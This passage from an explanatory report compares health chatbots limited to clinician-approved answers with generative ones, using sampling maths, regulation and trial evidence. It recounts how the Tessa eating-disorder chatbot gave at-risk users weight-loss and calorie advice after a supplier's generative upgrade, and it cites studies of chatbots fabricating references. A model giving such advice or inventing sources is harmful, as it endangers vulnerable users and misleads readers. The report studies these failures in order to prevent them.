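| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 100 hours |

Even within the bound in the last row, a service with 50,000 conversations a month could have up to 50 harmful ones.

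The rule also holds only if the reader notices every harmful reply. A reader who notices only 80% of them has in effect read fewer conversations, so the bound for 3,000 conversations rises to 0.125%. If the reader finds one harmful reply, the bound becomes about 4.7/*n* for *n* conversations, or 1.6% for 300.

A random sample may include too few rare situations to test them well. If one conversation in 100 involves an emergency, 3,000 random conversations contain about 30 emergencies. Finding no failures among those 30 shows only that the chatbot probably fails in fewer than 10% of emergencies. The team should read extra emergency conversations but keep them out of the random sample, because the 3/*n* rule works only if every conversation was equally likely to be chosen.

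An update can also make the old sample of reviewed replies irrelevant. If few replies differ between the old and new versions, reviewers can concentrate on those. If the supplier has replaced the whole matching model, reviewers should start counting again with a new sample.

### Why complaints and ratings miss harm

A person can complain about a wrong answer only after realising that it was wrong. Someone with a MART inhaler who gets the steps for a blue inhaler sees clear, confident advice from a trusted charity. If 200 people get a harmful answer, one in ten realises it is wrong, and one in ten of those writes in, the team gets only two complaints.

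Ratings are also weak evidence of safety, because they measure whether people liked an answer. In the 2018 study of voice assistants, the assistant that participants liked best also led to potential harm most often. People who leave after a fallback reply may not give a rating. The team should investigate every complaint, but a lack of complaints is very weak evidence that the chatbot is safe.

### Figures to track

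| Figure | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of typed questions that get an answer | It rises when the builder lowers the threshold, even if the extra answers are wrong |
| Fallbacks | Share of typed questions declined, sorted by reason | A fall can mean that wrong answers have replaced fallbacks |
| Mismatches | A clinician reads a random sample of answered questions | The reader may not know a fact that the user left out |
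| Missed emergencies | A clinician reads messages that the emergency check didn't flag | They are rare, so a small sample may contain none |
| Answers past their review date | Software counts them | One overdue answer about a dose can matter more than 20 about cleaning inhalers |

Missed emergencies take the most work to measure. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 messages are emergencies and the check flags 16 of them. Reading the flagged messages will reveal false alarms but none of the four misses, which are among the more than 900 messages the check didn't flag. One solution is to run a second check that flags messages on much weaker evidence, and have a clinician read everything it flags plus a small random sample of the rest.

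The team should record which software version produced each figure, and should keep separate figures for each language and for clicks and typed questions. If mismatches double the week after an update, the team should investigate the update first.

### Keeping answers current

If the team reviews each of 500 answers once a year, about ten are due each week. The builder has to decide what happens when a review is late. An answer about cleaning an inhaler can probably stay available until the team reviews it. The software should automatically suspend an overdue answer about a dose or a quarantine rule.

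Official advice can change the day after a scheduled review. To catch such changes, the builder can have software save a copy of each source page, compare it with the live page every night and alert a reviewer if the text has changed. One of Jennifer's volunteers wanted this kind of alert. The software should compare only the passage that the answer relies on, because reviewers who get an alert for every new menu or logo will soon ignore them.

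Any clinician on duty should be able to suspend a dangerous answer at once, and a second person can then decide whether to remove it permanently. But deleting an answer is risky, because the software may respond to the same questions with the next closest match. It is safer to keep the stored questions and replace the answer with a specific fallback, such as "We are checking our advice on this. Please ask a pharmacist."

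For each version of an answer, the library should record the text, its source, who wrote, checked and released it, and the release date. The chatbot's log should record which version each user saw. If a reviewer finds a wrong dose, the team can then work out how many people saw it and, if the service has their contact details, warn them.

The *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* from the MHRA, the UK's medical devices regulator, warns that people tend to check a system less closely once it has been accurate for a while. So a team that plants a few errors for its reviewers to find should keep doing so after release.

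### How Tessa came to give weight-loss advice

The problems in Tessa's early transcripts came from replies that its researchers had approved. Its failure in 2023 followed a change by its supplier.

Researchers built Tessa with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023) quotes Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, as saying that Tessa "couldn't go off the rails" because all its responses were written in advance. In a trial, concern about weight and shape fell more among women who used Tessa than among those who didn't. NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022, and the company Cass ran it for free.

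Later that year, Cass upgraded its software. According to its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, the upgrade included an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI, so Tessa could now write new replies. The trial results no longer described the program people were using.

In October 2022 NEDA passed on screenshots from Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorders association, showing that Tessa had told her to eat healthy snacks such as fruit instead of "an unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". The text soon disappeared. Rauws says it was prewritten and had nothing to do with generative AI, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote it. A record of who approved each answer would have settled this.

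Rauws also describes an incident in early 2023, when NEDA reported that an answer from the generative feature fell outside its guidelines. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, says she doesn't know which incident he means.

On 24 May 2023, the US broadcaster NPR reported that NEDA was closing its helpline, which had run for more than 20 years, while promoting the chatbot Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried the chatbot and asked how it supported people with eating disorders. Its suggestions included "healthy eating habits". When she asked for more detail, it gave her a figure for weekly weight loss and a daily calorie limit. *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023) reports that NEDA first dismissed her account and later deleted its statement. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after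 Maxwell sent the charity screenshots.

NEDA and Cass disagree about who authorised the change. Thompson told NPR that the charity "was never advised of these changes" and wouldn't have approved them. Rauws says the change was part of NEDA's contract. Both accounts could be true if the contract let Cass upgrade its product without asking about each change, but the news reports don't quote the contract. If Rauws is right about early 2023, someone at NEDA had already seen an unsuitable generated reply, perhaps without knowing that software had written it. According to Futurism's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* interview, Rauws also said that Tessa performed well in most cases and encouraged users to consult a healthcare provider.

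Thompson says in VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023) that traffic had surged by 600%, that some users were trying to trick the chatbot, Tessa, and that only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages were "off messaging". That is about 25. At that rate, someone who read 300 random messages would have had a 74% chance of missing all of them. Reading 3,000 would have cut the chance to 5%.

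Thompson also said that among the 5,289 people who had used Tessa, "we hadn't seen anything like that". Ostroff and Maxwell both worked in the field and knew what to look for. Someone at risk of an eating disorder might have welcomed the diet tips and seen no reason to complain.

### Controls that would have caught the change

A contract with a supplier should require the owner's written approval for any new language model, any new source of text and any change to how the software chooses a reply. It should also give the owner time to test each change, access to the logs and the right to restore the previous version. NEDA may have had little bargaining power over a free service, but it could have asked for these terms before offering Tessa to people at risk.

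A named clinician in the owner's organisation should approve each release after seeing the test results. Even a small set of tests would probably have exposed Tessa's new feature. For instance, a tester could have asked "How can I lose weight?" and checked whether Tessa replied with the correct prewritten refusal.

The owner should also test the live chatbot, in case the supplier changes it without notice. Software could ask it 50 fixed questions every night and report any reply that isn't in the approved library. After Tessa was withdrawn, Thompson told Yahoo Life that the chatbot "was a closed system" that would say it didn't understand if it had no reply (*An eating disorder chatbot was shut down after it sent 'harmful' advice*, 2023). That matches the original design, and nightly tests would have shown whether Tessa still worked that way.

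The most direct protection is a filter that blocks any generated reply that isn't identical to an approved one. Software can compute a fingerprint of each approved text, a short code that changes if anyone alters even a comma. Before the chatbot sends a reply, the filter computes the reply's fingerprint and substitutes the fallback if that code isn't on the approved list. If an answer includes a changing value, such as a daily case count, the filter has to check the template and the value separately.

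The owner needs to control both the filter and the list, because a supplier that controls them could switch both off in the same upgrade. The filter also doesn't catch mismatched replies, so it would have let through the misplaced praise in Tessa's early transcripts.

### US rules

Medical device law applies to a chatbot only if it counts as a device. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides this mainly by what the maker intends the software to do. The FDA's *Examples of Software Functions That Are NOT Medical Devices* lists first-aid encyclopedias, searchable reference works and general patient education, even if the software filters the information to suit the patient. But under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device.

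A library that explains how inhalers work is therefore probably not a device. If it asks for a baby's age and then tells the parent to get medical help immediately, that looks more like a recommendation, even though an expert wrote every word. The FDA doesn't enforce its requirements for every device of this kind, and its *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) concentrates on software that could put patients at risk if it malfunctioned. These guidance documents aren't legally binding.

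The US has no separate rules yet for generative devices. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a paper asking for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. MedTech Dive reported in September that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

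For devices that already use AI, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can have future changes reviewed in advance. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*), but other changes can still require one. A plan might cover retraining the matching software within tested limits. Adding generated answers to a fixed library is a much bigger change, and a manufacturer shouldn't assume its plan covers it.

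### EU and UK rules

In the EU, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, prevention or treatment, and it does more with data than store, send or simply search it. This test comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), which isn't legally binding. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026) says the result depends almost entirely on the purpose the maker claims, not on how the software works. Using fixed text therefore doesn't exempt a chatbot, although one that works like a simple search has a better case for exemption. DORDA's *Regulatory Boundaries in the Age of Health AI* notes that the European Commission proposed amendments in 2026 to clarify how the rules classify software.

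If an outside body had to certify a device, EU law requires the manufacturer to tell that body about any substantial changes it plans. Adding generated answers to the chatbot would very likely count as a substantial change.

The UK regulator, the MHRA, distinguishes most clearly between fixed and generated content, though only for mental health software. Under its *Digital Mental Health Technology*, a product with a medical purpose is not a medical device if it only shows fixed content, like a digital book in which the reader picks a chapter. It is a device if it personalises its output or uses AI to process information.

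A scripted menu fits the description of fixed content well. A chatbot that uses AI to match typed questions to approved answers probably doesn't, even if it shows every answer word for word. The guidance doesn't discuss that exact design, but it gives a similar example of a forum where people write the posts and AI labels them and filters what each user sees. The MHRA classes this as high functionality because nobody can check all the labels, and a wrong one could show someone a distressing post. The chatbot's software similarly chooses which approved answer each user sees.

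For generative products outside mental health, the MHRA's *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) is similar to the US and EU guidance. A general-purpose model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims, but it is likely to be one if a developer adapts or directs it to medical purposes. Manufacturers of devices in the lowest risk class certify their own products without an outside check.

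The MHRA expects makers of mental health software to review every change, update their risk assessment and evidence, and decide whether the change is significant or turns the product into a medical device. An upgrade like Tessa's would have needed that review in the UK because preventing a disease is a medical purpose and the new feature used AI to write replies.

A product that uses a language model can also change without any decision by its maker. The MHRA warns that the model's own behaviour can cause significant shifts. A builder who rents a model from another company should therefore name the exact version in the contract and rerun every test before accepting a new version.

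## Judging whether the restriction leaves users safer

Users of a chatbot that passes all its tests and satisfies a regulator can still end up worse off than if they had asked someone else. Whether limiting the chatbot to approved answers protects them depends on what they would use otherwise, which in 2026 is often an open generative chatbot. A trial could test this directly by giving some people the restricted chatbot and others a general one, then counting how many in each group came to harm. Nobody seems to have published such a trial. MATRI's trial in India comes closest because it randomly assigned users to generated or matched answers, but the results reported so far cover how many messages people sent, not how they fared.

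Researchers have instead compared fixed-answer chatbots with doctors, search engines, information sheets and ordinary care, usually on outcomes that are easier to measure than harm.

### Vik: a trial of the texts

*A Chatbot Versus Physicians to Provide Information for Patients With Breast Cancer* (Bibault, Chaix and colleagues, 2019) compared answers from Vik, the French breast cancer chatbot, with answers from a committee of cancer specialists to the 12 questions that people most often asked Vik. A second group of doctors checked both sets of answers for mistakes. Then 142 women with breast cancer each read one set, without knowing where it came from, and rated the information on a scale from 1 to 4. An average rating of 3 or more counted as a success, and the published success rates were 69% for Vik and 64% for the doctors.

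Those rates come from 49 and 46 women out of 71, a difference of three. The paper still reports overwhelming statistical evidence that Vik's answers were not meaningfully worse. Its narrow margin of error is consistent with a calculation that treats each woman's 19 ratings as if they came from 19 different women. If each woman counts once, a 90% interval for the true difference runs from about 9 points in the doctors' favour to 17 in Vik's. The 9 points are only just within the 10-point limit the researchers had set.

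The larger limitation is that patients did not type their own questions. The website showed each preset question with its stored answer, so the software could not pick the wrong answer or decline to give one. In the harm formula, this design fixed coverage at 100% and the mismatch share at zero. The trial therefore supports the narrower claim that patients can be about as satisfied with text written in advance as with text that specialists write for the occasion.

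On 9 of the 21 items in the satisfaction questionnaire, including some on the benefits and side effects of treatment, the trial couldn't show that Vik's answers were as good as the doctors'. Across both groups, 62% of the women wanted more information. The participants came from the mailing list of a patients' association and had an average age of 42. The researchers' affiliations include Wefight, the company that makes Vik.

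### Jennifer against a search engine

The experiment with Jennifer did involve live matching. In early 2021, Xiao and colleagues had 77 people answer five questions about COVID-19 using Jennifer and five using a search engine, nearly always Google. The questions dealt with common misconceptions and were hard enough that people in a pilot answered only about 20% of them correctly without help.

Participants answered 69% of the questions correctly with Jennifer and 52% with the search engine. They trusted Jennifer slightly more and reported about the same effort with each. The researchers chose the questions without checking what was in Jennifer's library, so the result is reasonable evidence that a large approved library can help people find facts.

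Even so, people using Jennifer got 31% of the questions wrong, so extra trust has risks as well as benefits. The paper doesn't separate possible causes such as missing answers, mismatches and misreading, but 15 participants commented that Jennifer didn't fully understand their questions.

The comparison is also old. Jennifer had already been in development for six months, and the researchers left out questions about vaccines because the facts were changing too fast. Anyone repeating the experiment now would need to compare Jennifer with a general chatbot as well as Google.

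### Trials that measured behaviour or symptoms

BRIDGE, the larger trial of the US chatbot for people considering a genetic cancer test, randomly assigned about 3,000 patients to the chatbot or to standard counselling. The two groups completed the pretest education and the test itself at equivalent rates, so the scripted chatbot apparently didn't put people off testing. But completion rates are little evidence of whether patients understood their results, and no evidence of whether anyone was harmed.

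Trials of vaccine chatbots have mostly measured attitudes. In a French trial by Altay and colleagues, people who spent a few minutes with a chatbot that answered common questions about COVID-19 vaccines became more favourable to vaccination than people who read a short text. Later trials in Thailand, Hong Kong and Singapore had mixed results, and in some groups chatbot users lost confidence in the vaccines more often than non-users did. An accurate answer can raise a worry the user didn't have before.

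The best evidence on health comes from ED ESSI, an Australian chatbot for people waiting for eating disorder treatment. In *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 60 people to a 30-minute scripted conversation or to information sheets on the same topics. Over three months, average scores for eating disorder symptoms, on a scale from 0 to 6, fell from 4.0 to 3.1 in the chatbot group and from 4.0 to 3.7 in the information sheet group. By then, 28 of the 30 chatbot users had started treatment, compared with 21 of the 30 people given information sheets.

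Because both groups received similar information, the scripted conversation itself may have helped. But participants knew which group they were in and reported their own symptoms. The difference in treatment is also hard to interpret, because everyone who turned down an appointment gave money as a reason.

The trial recorded no adverse events, but with 30 chatbot users, the true rate could still be around 10%. The researchers had also excluded people at high medical or psychiatric risk. ED ESSI led the conversation, so the trial didn't test how safely a chatbot handles questions that people write themselves.

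Researchers can also measure self-care and physical symptoms, which are much closer to harm than satisfaction scores are. *Scoping Review of Chatbot‐Based Approaches to Cancer Patient Education* describes a trial in Egypt that assigned 150 women with breast cancer to a chatbot with a fixed knowledge base, teaching by a nurse, or usual care. The trial recorded how well the women looked after themselves and how often and how badly they suffered side effects of chemotherapy.

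In everyday use, harm is harder to see. In *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*, Sharp, Marini and colleagues (2026) report no adverse events in 8,194 sessions with a rule-based chatbot. But nobody monitored the conversations, users were anonymous, and the team heard about problems only if someone reported them. About 92% of the 230 people who filled in a survey said they had found the information they wanted, but there were more than 35 sessions for every completed survey, and people who gave up early had less reason to fill one in.

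### How often open generative chatbots are wrong

Researchers have published many more error rates for chatbots without the restriction, but few measurements of harm. Draelos and colleagues collected answers to 222 questions from four of these chatbots in late 2024. Physicians judged 21.6% of the answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to be problematic, 27.5% from Gemini 1.5 Flash, 31.5% from GPT-4o and 43.2% from Meta's Llama 3. Claude gave the fewest unsafe answers, at 5%, and GPT-4o gave the most.

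A competent reviewer would have caught some of these errors. Several answers recommended giving water to babies, which can kill them, and an approved library would have prevented that. It would not necessarily have prevented the most common fault, failing to ask for an important fact. When GPT-4o was asked what to do about a child who had swallowed a penny, it didn't check whether the object might instead be a button battery, which needs emergency removal. A stored answer about swallowed coins would have the same flaw unless its author had thought of batteries.

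Only one physician rated each answer, and the researchers sent each question with no follow-up messages. They chose questions that asked for advice because those carried the most risk, so the rates would probably be lower for health questions in general.

A 2026 study in BMJ Open found even more faults. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that researchers put 250 prompts to five chatbots in February 2025, on subjects such as stem cells, nutrition and vaccines. They rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic. Open-ended prompts produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. The chatbots declined to answer only twice.

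The researchers designed the prompts to push the models towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated the rate. Some of the models were also old at the time. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the team tested ChatGPT 3.5, a version from 2022. The 50% figure is a fair warning about asking older models leading questions, but it is not a sound estimate of a current chatbot's error rate.

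Tests from the second half of 2026 look better, though they are small. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* covers 44 answers about a wrist injury. Four of Copilot's 11 answers and four of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 11 contained inaccurate or misleading information, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity had no such errors. None of the 44 answers was potentially harmful, but with so few answers, the true share of harmful ones could still be almost 7%. Bad advice about a wrist injury can also do less harm than bad advice about a sick baby.

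Chatbots' references are still unreliable. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that 18% to 50% of ChatGPT's references and 10% to 58% of DeepSeek's were fabricated, depending on the set of questions. Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. Readers can't use a fabricated reference to check the advice, even though the advice may still be correct.

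The choice of product matters as well as its date. In *Expert-rated accuracy and safety of patient-facing dental radiology responses*, experts compared ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot on 20 questions about dental X-rays and found less misinformation in ChatGPT's answer to every question. A builder who wants a figure for "general chatbots" therefore needs to know which ones the users have on their phones.

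### When people use a good model badly

Rating a chatbot's answers to well-written questions can overestimate how much it helps users. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some could use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest could use any source they liked. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the scenarios directly. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and they did no better at either task than participants who chose their own sources.

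The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers (Nature Asia, 2026).

The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Participants were also reading about invented illnesses, so they couldn't notice a new symptom or check where it hurt. But the gap of 60 percentage points is large enough to show that a model's exam score is a poor estimate of what its users will conclude.

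The finding isn't automatically evidence for approved answers, because people leave out the same details when they write to a restricted chatbot. Either kind of chatbot can ask for the missing details, so the comparison depends on how reliably each one does.

### Generated answers against experts' answers

Error rates for chatbots mean little without the rates for people. Draelos and colleagues suspect that doctors give unsafe answers far less than 5% of the time, but they didn't measure it. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, did. They took 4,257 written exchanges between Chinese cancer patients and 17 oncologists, and in May and June 2024 they had GPT-4 answer the same messages. Three other oncologists rated both sets of replies:

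| Type of message and who answered | Replies with a medical error | Replies that could harm the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining symptoms or tests: doctors | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Explaining symptoms or tests: GPT-4 | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| Deciding on treatment: doctors | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Deciding on treatment: GPT-4 | 3.1% | 2.9% |

The paper says that 2.0% and 3.1% of replies might lead to adverse outcomes, but its tables show that these percentages cover all replies with a medical error, including minor ones. It also reports no significant difference in accuracy for the explanations. With 2,364 replies on each side, an ordinary comparison of the two rates suggests that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

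GPT-4 did slightly worse than the oncologists in every row, but it gave more complete explanations. Replies that could cause significant harm were rare, with five from GPT-4 and seven from the doctors. Other doctors judged that 1.5% to 3.6% of real doctors' answers to their own patients could cause some harm. An approved library should do better, because its writers have more time and a second reader, but its builders shouldn't assume that none of its answers could cause harm.

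*Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* (Izadi, Mosavari and colleagues, 2026) compared seven chatbots from late 2023 with a group of surgeons, trainee specialists and general practitioners at a hospital in Iran. Both groups answered 40 common questions about an operation to reduce the size of the stomach. The chatbots scored higher, averaging 2.55 on a scale from −1 to 3, compared with 1.92 for the experts. Raters judged 5.36% of the chatbots' answers incorrect, compared with 17.34% of the experts'.

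The design of the comparison favoured the chatbots, because the experts had to answer aloud while the chatbots produced polished text, and the rating scale gave higher scores to more complete answers. Fully trained surgeons scored 2.36 and the best chatbot, ChatGPT-4, scored 2.94, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

More importantly for a chatbot that declines questions, the raters gave "I don't know" the lowest possible score, the same as a dangerous falsehood. The 2018 study of voice assistants in effect did the opposite, because it counted people who gave up as unharmed. A restricted chatbot would therefore score very badly under the Iranian method and very well under the other, even if its responses were identical. Readers should check how a comparison between designs scored unanswered questions before relying on it.

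By contrast, *Human vs. artificial intelligence* concludes that physicians outperformed ChatGPT at answering real questions about medicines. The chatbot's answers were typically more than twice as long as the physicians', and the evaluators correctly recognised almost all of the chatbot's answers, so their opinions of AI could have affected the scores. The same problem may affect other studies that describe their raters as blinded.

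### Putting numbers into the harm formula

This example uses invented values in the harm formula because nobody has measured the real ones. Harm is the chance that a question leads to someone getting hurt. Suppose the restricted chatbot answers 80% of questions, and that a correctly matched answer causes harm 0.2% of the time and a mismatched one 5% of the time. Suppose also that everyone it declines to answer asks a general chatbot instead, which causes harm 1% of the time.

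The 1% figure is at least plausible. If 5% of a general chatbot's answers are unsafe, as with the best model in late 2024, and one in five of those hurts somebody, then 1% of its answers cause harm (0.05 × 0.2). In the other four cases, the person might ignore the advice, ask a pharmacist, or follow it without being harmed.

If 5% of the restricted chatbot's answers are mismatches, the expected harm per question is

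$$0.8\,[0.95 \times 0.002 + 0.05 \times 0.05] + 0.2 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0055$$

which is 5.5 people hurt per 1,000 questions, compared with 10 if everyone used the general chatbot from the start. If 20% are mismatches, it becomes

$$0.8\,[0.80 \times 0.002 + 0.20 \times 0.05] + 0.2 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0113$$

and the restriction now hurts slightly more people than it protects. Both mismatch rates are realistic, since Rosa's was 7.5% overall with cancer patients and around 20% for typed questions in its first study.

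The earlier condition for answering a doubtful question also gives the break-even mismatch rate, with the general chatbot's harm, *g*, as the harm from declining:

$$m = \frac{g - h_a}{h_m - h_a} = \frac{0.01 - 0.002}{0.05 - 0.002} \approx 0.167$$

A declined question ends up with the general chatbot under either design, so it can't make one safer than the other. Increasing coverage by adding answers to the library therefore widens the safety gap between the designs but doesn't change which is safer, provided the mismatch rate stays the same.

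### How a safer general model changes the result

With the same restricted chatbot and different general ones, the expected number of people hurt per 1,000 questions is:

| Everyone uses the general chatbot | Restricted, 5% mismatches | Restricted, 20% mismatches | Break-even mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.5 | 13.3 | 37.5% |
| 10 | 5.5 | 11.3 | 16.7% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 10.3 | 6.3% |
| 2 | 3.9 | 9.7 | 0% |

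When the general chatbot's harm falls from 10 to 5, the restricted chatbot also becomes safer, because the people it declines to answer get better answers elsewhere. But its advantage over the general chatbot nearly disappears, and Rosa's 7.5% would no longer be good enough. In the last row, the general chatbot is as safe as a correctly matched approved answer, so any mismatch makes the restriction harmful on average.

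General models seem to be moving down this table. *Between Help and Harm*, a study of replies to people in a mental health crisis, found that OpenAI's gpt-5-nano handled such messages more safely than the older gpt-4o-mini. It also found persistent risks in the models it tested. Makers have released several stronger models since. How far they have moved is uncertain, because tests like the one on wrist injuries are too small to distinguish 2 people hurt per 1,000 from 20.

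The restricted chatbot can improve too. If warnings at the top of risky answers cut the share of mismatches that cause harm from 5% to 2%, the break-even mismatch rate against a general chatbot that hurts 5 people per 1,000 rises from 6.3% to 16.7%.

A general chatbot's average harm across the public can understate its harm to the users of a specialist service. A diet tip may be harmless to nearly everyone who asks about weight but dangerous to someone using a service for eating disorders. A specialist service should therefore estimate the general chatbot's harm from messages its own users send, rather than from a study of the public.

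### Where declined users go

The calculation assumes that everyone the restricted chatbot declines to answer turns to a general chatbot. Many probably do. Flashman (2026) writes in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* that a recurring theme at patient safety workshops in October 2026 was patients now using AI where they once used Google. But some people will phone a nurse, and others will guess or put off getting help.

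Suppose half of them ask the general chatbot, with a 1% chance of harm. A quarter reach a nurse, with a 0.2% chance, and a quarter guess, with a 4% chance. The average harm from declining is then

$$0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.25 \times 0.002 + 0.25 \times 0.04 = 0.0155$$

Coverage now matters, because declining is worse than sending everyone to the general chatbot. The restricted design can tolerate a mismatch rate of about 14% at 80% coverage, but only about 5% at 50% coverage. If a nurse took over every declined question instead, the limit at 80% coverage would be about 21%.

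The people who guess are only a quarter of the group but account for almost two-thirds of the harm from declining to answer. Getting them to ask anyone else, including a good general chatbot, would reduce that harm more than adding answers to rare questions. A builder might therefore openly direct people with low-risk questions to a general chatbot and tell them which facts to include, such as their age and medicines.

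None of the trials described here followed up the people a chatbot had declined to answer. JEM's fallback is to reply that it is "just a simple bot", suggest its buttons and list crisis services. In the survey, most respondents planned to seek more support, but the 18 who hadn't found the information they wanted are too few to show where such people go. With its users' consent, a service could replace the weakest guess in the calculation by asking a sample of unanswered users the next day what they did.

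### Whether fixed-answer products keep their users

An approved answer can protect only the people who use the chatbot. If 40% of them find it stiff and switch to a general chatbot for everything, the harm in the first example rises from 5.5 to 7.3 people per 1,000 questions. The restricted design would still be safer, but would lose 40% of its benefit.

There is little good evidence on how many people switch. The share of Brisa's users who would recommend it fell during 2023, when ChatGPT was becoming popular, but the numbers were tiny. JEM's users exchanged an average of about six messages per session in Australia and four in Canada, but the researchers couldn't tell whether anyone came back because JEM had no logins.

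Woebot, a counselling program with scripted answers that about 1.5 million people had used, shut down on 30 June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for authorisation. She said new language models made this harder because the company wanted to use them and the regulator had not worked out how to handle them. This is the company's own explanation, and loss of users might have played a part, but the closure isn't evidence that people rejected scripted answers in favour of ChatGPT.

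It does show another risk for users. When a free product closes, everyone who relied on it has to go elsewhere at once. An owner planning a closure should treat it as declining every question and provide a fallback that names a service people can reach.

### How large a decisive trial would be

A trial to replace the invented numbers would have to detect rare events. It would need about 6,000 people in each group, each asking one question, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5.5 and 10 people hurt per 1,000. Vik's trial had 71 people in each group and Jennifer's experiment had 77 in all, so neither could have detected a difference in harm of that size even if the researchers had looked for one.

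Serious harm is even rarer, and it would be wrong to let people act on dangerous advice just to count how many are harmed. Written scenarios, like those in the 2018 study of voice assistants, are a cheaper substitute, as long as the clinicians who rate the danger don't know which chatbot each participant used. Because many participants in such studies choose a risky action, a few hundred people per group may be enough. Participants who get no answer must also say what they would do next, or the trial will have the same problem scoring unanswered questions.

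### When each design is safer

The case for approved answers is strongest when a question has one right answer for almost everyone, or when the user can give the facts that determine the answer by pressing a few buttons. Examples include the steps for an asthma attack, once the chatbot knows the person's age and inhaler, and facts that only the clinic has, such as its instructions for the morning of an operation. The case is stronger still if a nurse handles the questions the chatbot declines and a clinician has paid time to keep the answers up to date.

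The case for the restriction weakens when the right answer depends on many details that people describe in their own words. Stored answers won't fit someone with three illnesses and nine medicines well, and most of their questions would end in a mismatch or a fallback. A good generative chatbot that asks follow-up questions may be safer there, especially for people who have no doctor to turn to. The case also weakens if the library is out of date, or if the mismatch rate for typed questions is above the break-even point and the team can't reduce it.

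Many services will get questions of both kinds and can divide them by subject, roughly as MATRI does. They should work out a separate break-even rate for each subject, because a mismatch about bleeding in pregnancy does far more harm than one about what to pack for the hospital.

The choice also needs revisiting, because general chatbots change even when the library of approved answers doesn't. Once a year, and after any major release, clinicians could rate how the restricted chatbot and the most popular general ones reply to the same 300 real messages, with identifying details removed. They should include messages the restricted chatbot declined to answer, and rate what those users would probably do next.
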